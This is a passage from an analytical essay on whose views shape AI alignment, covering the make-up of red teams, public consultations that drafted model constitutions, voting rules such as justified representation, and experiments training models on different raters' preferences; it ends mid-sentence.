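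Red teamers may have little say in what they test. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, most of whom worked on or studied red teams. The practitioners rarely drew on research about users. Asked whom they were protecting, they named different groups, including easily persuaded people, teenagers and customers of a shopping platform. One government project gave its testers a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and asked them to check whether the model would produce any. One company recruited especially aggressive users as attackers, an approach that suits a search for malicious use but not for harm to people who use a product innocently.

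Rank mattered as well. Two interviewees said their superiors had pressed them to go easy on the team defending the system. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. At another company, managers gradually gave the work of checking AI-generated pornography to women, partly because they thought women were less likely to quit. A headcount there would show that women were well represented, but not that managers had decided what they would look at. An audit should therefore also record who chose the subjects and who could act on the findings.

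Neither interview study can show how common these practices are. Both samples were small and made up of volunteers, and only three of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed worked in industry.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave participants more say in what to test. Its *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes a November 2024 event for 54 experts in fields such as culture and language, from nine Asian countries. In workshops beforehand, participants discussed which kinds of bias to test, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* reports that they helped identify the top three concerns for each country. More than 300 people from seven countries took part online, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, and the tests covered regional languages as well as English. This is a better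 way to discover local harms than sending one list to every country, although concerns outside the top three could still go untested.

Including more countries in a later round does not necessarily fill such gaps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 countries, but this time they tested whether applications leaked data. The results therefore do not show how the models handle local stereotypes in the five additional countries.

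### When volunteers' languages set the limits

Who volunteers can limit what red teaming covers, even when organisers choose the subjects. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) created RedVox, a set of harmful requests for testing models that accept speech. They took the requests from existing collections, and 52 volunteer researchers from seven institutions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa adapted and recorded them. RedVox covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish because the volunteers spoke those languages.

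Eight models gave unsafe replies to 5.1% of the English requests and 10.0% of the requests in the other languages. All five languages have many speakers and plenty of training data, so the result gives reason to worry about languages with fewer speakers and less data. But RedVox has no data on those languages, and the gap could be larger or smaller there. Of 38 speech models that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, only three came with any documented safety tests outside English.

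Only half of the volunteers, 26 people, allowed their recordings to be released. In a survey afterwards, 61.5% said they would be uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves speaking harmful content, and many feared being recognised by their voice. Leaving out the withheld recordings barely changed the ranking of the models. But an outside auditor has recordings from only the 26 people who agreed, and groups with more to fear from being recognised may be less likely to have agreed.

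### A table of groups and harms

Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers answer questions before they start, including why they chose each member, how varied the team is, what expertise it has and what its blind spots might be. A coverage table makes blind spots easier to identify. Each row is a group that a model could harm, and each column is a type of harm. Each cell in the invented example below shows the total number of attempts, the number made by members of the group, and the number of harmful replies.

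| Group at risk | Dangerous advice | Demeaning stereotypes | Leaked personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet owners | 240 / 180 / 12 | 60 / 45 / 3 | 90 / 70 / 0 |
| Dog handlers | 30 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Recent immigrants | 20 / 4 / 1 | 150 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The empty cells show that the team recorded no attempts. They don't show whether the model is safe there or why nobody tried. The team may have had no dog handlers, or may have assigned them other work. Members may have found the subject too distressing, or the organisers may have judged the harm unlikely. If the team briefly noted the reason in each empty cell, an auditor could tell a decision from an oversight.

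A cell with attempts but no harmful replies can also mislead. Even if the 30 attempts on dangerous advice for dog handlers were a random sample of possible attempts, finding no harmful replies would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Red-team attempts are not a random sample, and 30 versions of one question reveal less than 30 different questions would. No handler made any of these attempts, and if no handler judged the replies either, the raters may have accepted advice that a handler would recognise as dangerous. Immigrants made only six of the 150 attempts in their cell for stereotypes, so that cell is less well covered than its total suggests.

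Filling every cell soon requires a large number of attempts. As in the earlier calculation for small groups of raters, a team needs 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. STAR's 15 groups and two rules on hate speech and stereotypes make 30 cells, or 1,770 attempts. Splitting each group into six age bands would raise that to 10,620, more than the total number of conversations in STAR. Developers therefore have to choose which cells matter most, and people from the groups in the rows are well placed to advise them.

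The table cannot reveal gaps in a row or column that nobody thought to include. If Anthropic's researchers had not thought of code as a category, their exercise would have had no empty cell for harmful code. Participants in workshops like those in Singapore can suggest new rows and columns before testing, and complaints from users can lead to more after release. An "other" column also helps, and Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers used that label often. But it can only include harms that someone on the team tried to find.

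## Publicly drafted constitutions and the views they drop

Raters and red teamers supply examples, from which a model learns general rules. A constitution states the rules directly, and a developer can ask members of the public to help draft it. This can bring in concerns that no employee would have thought of, but a concern can be dropped at several steps before the final document. People who hold it must be invited and pass the screening. The prompts must lead someone to raise it, other participants must vote for it, and editors must keep it when they merge similar statements. The developer can still reject it after that.

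Two public consultations are documented well enough to trace participants' views through most of these steps. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow, then trained a model on the answers. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which the company used to revise its Model Spec.

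### Invitation and screening

A survey company recruited the American participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not let the researchers include race, so they could not check whether the sample's racial makeup matched the population's.

They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without the screen had produced more spam. One question asked which topics people had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and another asked which subjects they had read news articles about in the past four months. Only those who picked generative AI or ChatGPT in both answers could take part.

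Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen was stricter than that. It would have excluded someone who used ChatGPT every week but had not talked about it recently. The sample could therefore match the country on all four recorded traits and still exclude everyone who paid little attention to AI, including people who encounter it mainly because an employer or a government office uses it.

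OpenAI's participants had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. About a third lived in the United States. The number of countries participants lived in is therefore a poor guide to how well they represented those countries. People in Japan or Chile who read English well enough to compare chatbot answers may differ from their neighbours in education, work and contact with other cultures.

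Recruiting participants online can also skew a sample's views of AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the work of ten teams that the company funded to test ways of consulting the public. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behave. An online consultation may therefore overstate public approval of a developer's existing rules. Using age or education to correct for self-selection may not remove this skew, as with other traits that nobody records.

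Most of the teams also had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide. Even when people took part, their words were not always recorded accurately. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held discussions online and in person, but speech recognition software transcribed Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon poorly.

### The starting statements and prompts

Huang and colleagues used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements because pilot participants who had no examples often proposed off-topic rules. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but anyone who gave up earlier could not raise a new concern.

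Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. Moderators removed duplicates and anything they considered nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, though they rewrote statements where they could. The paper does not give a count for each reason, so its totals do not show how many distinct views they removed.

One statement they removed as irrelevant was "The AI should report illegal activity". They reasoned that a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. The rule may have been a bad one, but participants never got to vote on it because the training method could not implement it.

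OpenAI asked about particular cases instead of general rules. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining the ranking. Concrete cases can reveal disagreements that general rules hide, since two people who both want an assistant to be "fair" may choose opposite answers to a question about immigration. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can hide such disagreements.

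The choice of prompts limited what OpenAI could discover, however. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used prompts built around 12 sections of the Model Spec that seemed open to dispute, such as those on empathy, fairness and political manipulation. Participants could therefore object to an existing rule more easily than propose one the company had never considered. For example, a dog handler had no obvious place to mention animals if no prompt involved them.

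### Voting

The average participant in the American exercise voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, so roughly 86% of the possible votes are missing. If 20 of the 1,002 participants had been dog handlers, about three of them would have voted on a typical statement.

Polis sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to more than 1,002, a discrepancy that the paper does not explain.) The researchers then ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus:

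group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Multiplying the shares prevents the larger group from imposing a rule that the smaller one opposes. If 95% of group A and 20% of group B agree with a statement, it scores only 0.19.

The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted documents of similar length so that they could compare the models trained on them. The cut-off was a score of 0.723, and the median was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell below it.

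A statement could miss the cut-off even if about 86% of participants agreed with it. If 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one agreed, the score would be 0.72, which is just too low. Even if everyone in the smaller group agreed, the statement would still need support from at least 72.3% of the larger group. Either group can therefore block a principle that the other supports.

Groups smaller than the two that Polis identified cannot even block a statement. If 5% of each group strongly opposes a statement that everyone else supports, it scores 0.90 and passes easily. One of the grant teams, Collective Dialogues, saw this in practice. A few people in every session felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced policies that they strongly opposed. Yet every guideline the team's process produced with US participants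 had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

OpenAI also reports that many teams saw public opinion change often, even from day to day, so a statement that missed a cut-off by a few thousandths might have passed a week later.

### What the American public left out

Huang and colleagues published examples of statements that failed. Some had little support overall, such as a demand that developers not train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others divided the two groups, including one that would have put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers had written both of these as starting statements, to cover a range of perspectives.

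When a constitution drops both sides of a dispute, the trained model still has to respond if a user asks about it, so the omission isn't necessarily neutral. Huang and colleagues note that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. They also found that participants mostly agreed with one another, but this may be partly because many statements were as hard to oppose as "AI should be respectful".

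The public constitution also doesn't mention non-Western cultures in any of its 75 principles, although one of the starting statements asked the AI to respect non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's existing constitution had four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. A sample of Americans can rightly decide many things about an American product, but it is the wrong group to decide how a model should treat people in other countries.

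Nobody knows which Americans held the views that failed. The researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group because of privacy risks, and because they did not want to claim that participants spoke for a whole group. They acknowledged that such an analysis could help ensure marginalised people are represented. They released the anonymous votes, so outsiders can still look for clusters of people who were repeatedly on the losing side.

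### Merging and rewording

Three people independently combined similar statements and then settled their differences by discussion. Most of the merges look harmless, such as combining "AI should be law-abiding" with a rule against overriding the law, but others lost part of the meaning. One participant wanted the AI to "show concern for all" while sticking to facts and keeping its opinions to itself. The merged version kept only the part about sticking with facts over opinion. Another participant asked for information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum", which became "all sides of a situation".

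Merging also removes evidence of how often people raised an idea, as when ten statements about bias and objectivity became four. Huang and colleagues argue that keeping the duplicates would have given those ideas arbitrary extra weight, since people may have submitted them without seeing that someone else already had. That argument is sensible for training, but an auditor would still want the original counts. Anthropic's own constitution did not limit repetition this way and used the word "harmless" six times.

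Readers can see these losses because the published table of merges sets the original statements beside the new wording. Any developer that edits public input could publish a similar table with little effort.

### Long and short versions of the same views

For each prompt, OpenAI's participants ranked answers and rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Hitzig and colleagues used these ratings to build CoVal, a dataset covering 986 prompts.

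The researchers released CoVal in two versions. CoVal-full averages about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. CoVal-core has up to four per prompt, which the researchers selected with the help of a language model for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. They say the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes separate criteria for using Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, avoiding religious commentary unless the user wants it, and pointing out patriarchal power. The core version calls for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. It omits the request for Islamic context, and its readers would not know that anyone had made it.

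Language models first filtered out criteria that seemed unclear, too subjective or largely irrelevant, so these never reached either version. A model could classify a concern as irrelevant because it is unfamiliar to the model. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions can reflect the models' quirks, and they had people review some of the work.

To score an answer with the full version, they add up the contributions of the criteria that it meets and divide by the highest achievable total. For each criterion,

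contribution = average rating × fourth root of the number of raters

| Invented criterion | Raters | Average rating | Fourth root | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concern that its author rates 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| A criterion that 16 people rate 5 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| A criterion that eight people rate 10 and eight rate −10 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The formula is a compromise between adding up the ratings and averaging them. Adding them up would give the group of 16 ten times as much influence as the lone author (80 against 8), while averaging would put the lone author ahead (8 against 5). With the fourth root, the lone author comes fairly close to the group (8 against 10), but even a maximum rating of 10 would only equal the group's contribution.

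The main problem for the lone author is that nobody else saw the concern. OpenAI did not show participants each other's criteria, so each criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. If 15 other people had seen this concern and also rated it 8, it would have contributed 16 ratings. Few raters can therefore mean either that few people share a view or that nobody asked them. A second round, in which participants rate one another's criteria, would show which is true. Polis does this automatically by showing new statements to later voters.

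The last row of the table shows a different kind of loss. Eight of the 16 raters want the answer to do something and the other eight want it to avoid doing so, so the criterion contributes nothing, just as if all 16 had been indifferent.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. Everyone ranked new answers to a subset of 140 prompts. In both groups, and with both versions of CoVal, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the full version's scores matched the combined rankings on 75% of pairs, and the core version's on 76%.

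This is good evidence that the criteria capture something about common preferences beyond those of the people who wrote them, but no evidence that shortening the list was harmless to minorities. The test measured how well the scores predict what a typical person or the whole crowd prefers, and dropping an uncommon concern can leave those predictions just as accurate. Checking for lost views would require comparing the full and shortened lists separately among people who had rated the dropped criteria highly.

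### The developer's review

To find out where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a model use the Spec to rank the same answers that participants had ranked. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate the public's agreement with the Spec, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI notes probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

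The company then based its proposed changes on preferences that participants shared. Suppose 70% of participants want the model to refuse the prompt about disciplining a pet, as the Spec calls for, and 30% want it to give advice on using the lead. The Spec already matches the majority view, so the minority's objection leads to no proposal. OpenAI writes that disagreements among participants are important and leaves them to future research.

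OpenAI also lost some details when it turned rankings into rules. It tried both an automated process and one led by a researcher. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this.

Finally, OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or because they were impractical. Changes to the rules with the highest authority were the least likely to be adopted. A company has good reasons to keep the last word, since participants judged answers one at a time and did not consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not check the final wording with them. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence and had no authority over the result.

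The constitutions now in use describe public input only in general terms. OpenAI says the public feedback behind changes to the Model Spec has come through feedback forms, public critiques and efforts to gather democratic input. In the acknowledgements of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers but do not mention a public consultation. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Ramesh's *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (October 2026) reported that the company was also consulting religious thinkers.

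An invited expert, such as a monk or a lawyer, may well raise a concern that a survey would miss. But a few experts do not represent any defined population, so an auditor has nothing to compare them with. The auditor can only ask whom the company invited, what they advised and which advice the company rejected.

### A test for groups left with nothing

An auditor who has the votes can test whether the final list of statements ignores a large group. The test comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) applies it to platforms such as Polis by treating the choice of statements as a committee election, in which participants are the voters, statements are the candidates, and agreeing with a statement counts as approving it.

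With n participants and a list of k principles, each principle corresponds to n/k people. The list satisfies justified representation if

every group of at least n/k people who all approve one statement includes someone who approves a principle on the list

Suppose 100 people choose five principles, so a group needs 20 members to qualify for representation. If 51 people approve one set of statements and the other 49 approve a different set, the five most popular statements all come from the majority's set. The list fails because the 49 agree with one another but approve nothing on it. Replacing one of the five principles with a statement that all 49 approve would make the list pass.

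The test requires only one satisfied member in the group of 49, but it applies to every possible group, including one made up only of people who approve nothing on the majority's list. If 29 of the 49 approved something on the list, the other 20 would still make it fail. A list fails if any 20 people approve none of its principles but all approve the same rejected statement.

A united group of 15 has no protection, however strongly its members feel. Longer lists protect smaller groups. A list of seven principles would protect these 15, because it lowers the threshold to 100/7, or about 14.3 people.

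The test also sets only a minimum, since 49% of participants can end up with just one principle in five. A stricter version, extended justified representation, requires more for larger groups. If a group of 40 agrees on two statements, at least one member must approve of two or more principles on the list.

Proportional approval voting is one method that always chooses a list that passes both versions. Each person adds 1 point to a list's score for the first principle they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A list of five principles from the majority scores 51 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 116. A list of three from the majority and two from the minority scores 51 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 49 × (1 + 1/2), or 167, the highest score possible here.

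Widely popular principles can make the test too easy to pass. The American public constitution has 75 principles and 1,002 participants, so a group needs only 14 people who share a statement to qualify. Twenty dog handlers would be enough, but any handler who approves of truthfulness already counts as represented, even if the list contains nothing about animals. Halpern and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by first removing every statement that more than 60% of participants approved. Doing the same here would remove every principle, because each needed the support of at least 72.3% of both groups to be included. Justified representation is therefore most informative for short lists on divisive questions.

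### When most votes are missing

The definition assumes that everyone has voted on every statement, but in a Polis consultation on ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments and voted on an average of about 11 each.

Missing votes matter because the test depends on which combinations of statements each person approves. Suppose a list has room for two principles, half of the participants approve only statement X, and the other half approve both Y and Z. Each statement has 50% support. Choosing Y and Z leaves half of the participants without any principle they approve, but an auditor can discover this only if some people have voted on at least two of the three statements.

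Larger combinations of statements soon have too few voters in common. If Polis had assigned statements at random in the American exercise, about 19 people would have voted on both statements in an average pair. Two or three would have voted on all three in an average set of three, and nobody would have voted on all four in most sets of four.

Halpern and colleagues proved that if a platform decides in advance which statements each person votes on, the number of voters needed to guarantee justified representation can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements could then require more than 2,000 times as many people. This is a worst case, but it means that no plan fixed in advance can offer a general guarantee.

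Halpern and colleagues propose using earlier votes to choose which statements each new participant sees. The platform starts with a provisional list and asks people to vote on it together with some promising alternatives. If an alternative would raise the list's score under proportional approval voting, it replaces a statement on the list, and the process continues with new participants. One drawback is that early voters influence what later ones see. The guarantee also fails for statements that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them, so the researchers suggest a deadline for submissions.

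They simulated this on data from 13 Polis consultations, in which each person voted on 20 statements, and chose lists of 5, 7 and 10. They used software to predict votes missing from the real data and treated the predictions as true. Their best method produced a list that they could confirm met the stricter standard in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular statements did so in 62%, even with access to all the votes.

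### Comparing ways to choose a list

Many platforms use bridging methods, such as group-aware consensus, which favour statements supported across opposing groups. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that bridging often fails to protect minorities. They used answers to ten questions about campus protests from Remesh, a platform similar to Polis. For each question, they chose eight comments in three ways: by most approvals, by the highest minimum approval among left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants, and by scores from a program that rates text for qualities such as reasoning and respect.

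They then chose the comments again, this time requiring each list to satisfy justified representation. The table shows how often the original lists met this requirement and how many participants approved none of the comments on them.

| Selection rule | Questions on which the original list passed | Participants with nothing, original list | Participants with nothing, after adding the requirement |
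|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% |
| Bridging across political groups | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% |
| Text score | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% |

The requirement reduced total approvals by only about 5% for lists chosen by approvals, and reduced the bridging score by about 6% for the bridging lists. It also improved representation for all three political groups under both rules, although the test uses no information about anyone's politics. An auditor can therefore apply the test without demographic data, and it can protect groups that nobody has identified.

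The text score's success is surprising because the program does not use votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that the qualities it scores highly may appeal to a wider range of people. They also note that Remesh had predicted most of the votes. If its predictions favour longer comments, that could also explain the result, because the program tends to score longer comments highly.

On every question, two comments or fewer were enough to pass the test, so at least six places on the list did not have to represent anyone. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compare stricter rules that address this. Balanced justified representation assigns participants to the chosen statements in equal numbers, so with 100 people and five statements, each statement must represent 20 people. Any 20 people who all approve one statement must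 include someone assigned to it. Hafid and colleagues also designed their own version, DiverseBJR, which avoids statements whose votes nearly match those of one already chosen.

They tested these rules on six of the Remesh questions. The table shows results for the two most controversial questions, where five randomly chosen statements included none that represented the views of more than 20% of participants.

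| Method | What it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Popular statements | Represented people no better than a random choice, and often worse |
| Bridging | Support in every political group | Found the most widely accepted statements, but usually represented fewer people than the three justified representation methods |
| Diversity | Statements with different patterns of votes | Covered the range of opinion best, and sometimes represented more people on longer lists |
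| Justified representation, ordinary and balanced | Large groups that share a view | Represented many more people on short lists |
| DiverseBJR | Large groups, without near-duplicates | Usually represented the most people on lists of two or three |

No method was best at everything. A developer who wants a few rules that nobody strongly opposes has a reason to use bridging. One who wants to know what the main groups think should use a method that guarantees representation. This form of bridging also requires data on each participant's politics, and it bridges only the divisions that someone recorded.

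Two controversial questions are a small basis for ranking methods, and most of these votes were predictions too. A prediction based on other people's votes could make someone with unusual views look more typical than they are, which would hide the people an auditor is looking for. Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison on complete votes from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK and found similar results, which makes it less likely that the predictions explain the differences between methods.

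### Views that never came to a vote

Justified representation uses only participants' votes on submitted statements. If 30 of 100 participants would accept a sharp tug on a dog's lead but nobody submits a statement about it, the test cannot detect that they share this view. The same happens if a moderator removes the statement before anyone votes on it. People whom the organisers never invited are not counted as voters, so a list could give every participant something they approve of and still ignore everyone who failed the screening.

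Organisers can reduce these gaps by keeping the statements they removed and putting a random sample of them to a vote. They can also ask some of the people they screened out to vote on the final list of principles and suggest missing ones. If those people approve few of the principles, or keep proposing the same new one, the screening probably removed a point of view along with the spam.

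## Training with and without a group

Finding that a group is missing does not show that its absence changed the model. The most direct test is to change who supplies the judgments, hold everything else fixed, and compare the results. This requires many ratings from people whose traits are recorded, and PRISM is one of the few public preference datasets that provide them.

### Letting different people choose the model

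For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from an AI model, then held up to six conversations. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. An anonymous code links each score to the person's profile. Two of the samples, one British and one American, roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

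In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied who chose among them. They drew a group of participants, found the model with the highest average rating in that group, and calculated how satisfied other people would be if everyone had to use it. They repeated this many times for seven kinds of group: random draws of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the census-matched sample, and draws of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

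Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the US sample, groups of men chose worse for the population as a whole than mixed groups did. Groups of White people appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size, but worse for people who were not White.

An invented example shows how leaving out a minority can raise the average. Suppose 75% of people give model X 72 points and model Y 70, while the other 25% give X 60 and Y 65. Overall, X averages 69 and Y 68.75, which is close enough that a mixed group of 100 will often pick Y by chance. A group drawn only from the majority picks X more reliably. Each time the choice changes from Y to X, overall satisfaction rises by a quarter of a point and the minority's falls by five points. An auditor who checked only the overall average would conclude that excluding the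 minority had helped.

No choice of sample could have satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if ratings were random.

Chance also affects which models a panel prefers. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the models by their preferences, the top ten models were fairly even. Two panels recruited in the same way can therefore prefer different models, so a single panel is weak evidence about the effect of its make-up.

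### What the participants asked for

Ratings show which reply a person preferred but not why. PRISM's participants also wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* classifies these answers by the values they mention. Forty-nine percent of participants asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. They meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted all sides of a question, and a few wanted facts that people don't like to hear.

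Other requests conflicted. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what a model may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than women to ask for a friendly, supportive model, after controlling for other traits. The researchers treat such group differences as hypotheses. Two people who classified the same answers agreed only moderately.

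The researchers also fact-checked 50 of the conversations. Nine of the 12 replies that made factual claims contained an error, and in two cases the participant had picked the reply with the most errors. A high rating therefore doesn't always mean that a model gave people what they said they wanted. This also limits what the sampling experiment can show about their welfare.

All PRISM participants speak English, and the reanalysis finds little coverage of the Global South, with participants from only one African country and two South American ones. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to simulate the absence of men or White Americans, but not the absence of people who speak only Swahili.

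### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Kirk and colleagues' experiment selected among existing models, whereas Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to train new ones in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They selected raters with the kind of lottery used to pick citizens' assemblies. They set quotas from US population figures for seven traits, including religion, education and employment, and required each category to come within 10% of its target. The lottery chooses among the panels that meet these quotas so that the rater least likely to be selected has as large a chance as possible.

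Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the hard panel, they drew one panel of 145 raters, the largest the quotas allowed, and trained only on those raters' choices. For the soft panel, they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of selection, so a rater with a 60% chance counted twelve times as much as one with a 5% chance. Both versions gave each rater the same influence before weighting, however many comparisons the rater had made.

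The two methods have the same aim on average. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the raters' choices. For panels of 145,

average loss over all possible panels = sum over raters of (chance of selection × rater's loss) / 145

Soft weighting also minimises the right-hand side, so using the soft panel is equivalent to averaging over every panel the lottery could have drawn.

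The researchers used direct preference optimization to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained models on all of PRISM without weights and on its census-matched US sample. They scored the models against the 75 principles that Huang and colleagues had collected from the American public. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to every question five times. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The last column is the average number of the other four models that each model beat.

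| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| Census-matched US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time and the US sample's model 57.6% of the time. The soft panel's model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time. The order was the same at all three sizes.

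Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring a model closer to the public's values, but representation does not easily explain the hard panel's lead. If it were the cause, the soft panel should have done about as well, because it has the same average goal and ten times the data, but it barely beat the unweighted pool. Even that small gain may not come from representation, because the soft panel also equalised raters' influence and the unweighted pool did not.

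The hard panel's lead might also come from repetition. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data trained on each comparison more often, and the ranking in the table follows the number of passes over the data. The researchers retrained the two small-data models with fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as the others', and the ranking stayed the same. But the hard panel's model still made about 12 passes over its data. Training on 145 randomly chosen raters for the same number of steps would separate the effect of representation from that of a small dataset, but the five conditions did not include this.

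The researchers sampled only one panel, so the result may also reflect a lucky draw. Their margins of error cover variation among GPT-5.2's rankings, but not among panels or training runs. The panel matched US quotas, but only 56 of the 145 raters came from PRISM's US study. Most Americans in the consultation supported each of the 75 principles, so a high score doesn't show that a minority was better served.

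### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared groups more directly by training separate models on each group's ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

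Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated the replies as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than a difference in average scores.

The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group in a pair, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White raters' than with Black raters'. These effects were small but appeared across the seven models, so who rated the replies affected what the models learned.

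The scores don't show which group's model was better, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of emotional awareness to every model and Black raters may have been using a different one. It would be fairer to have Black and White participants judge both models. Agreement on toxicity was also low within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whether the raters were men or women. The next table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with no training.

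| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only items on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. It also supplied about three training examples per reply instead of one, but averaging the ratings did nearly as well with only one per reply. The advantage therefore probably comes from information that a majority vote discards, such as a single strong objection. The poor result for unanimous items is harder to interpret because raters disagreed on about 85% of replies, which left little data.

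### Varying a group's share

A group can also be present in the training data but outnumbered. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied one group's share of the data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used US survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differed, such as 200 questions that divided Democrats from Republicans. Each training example gave one group's majority answer. They scored the trained models by

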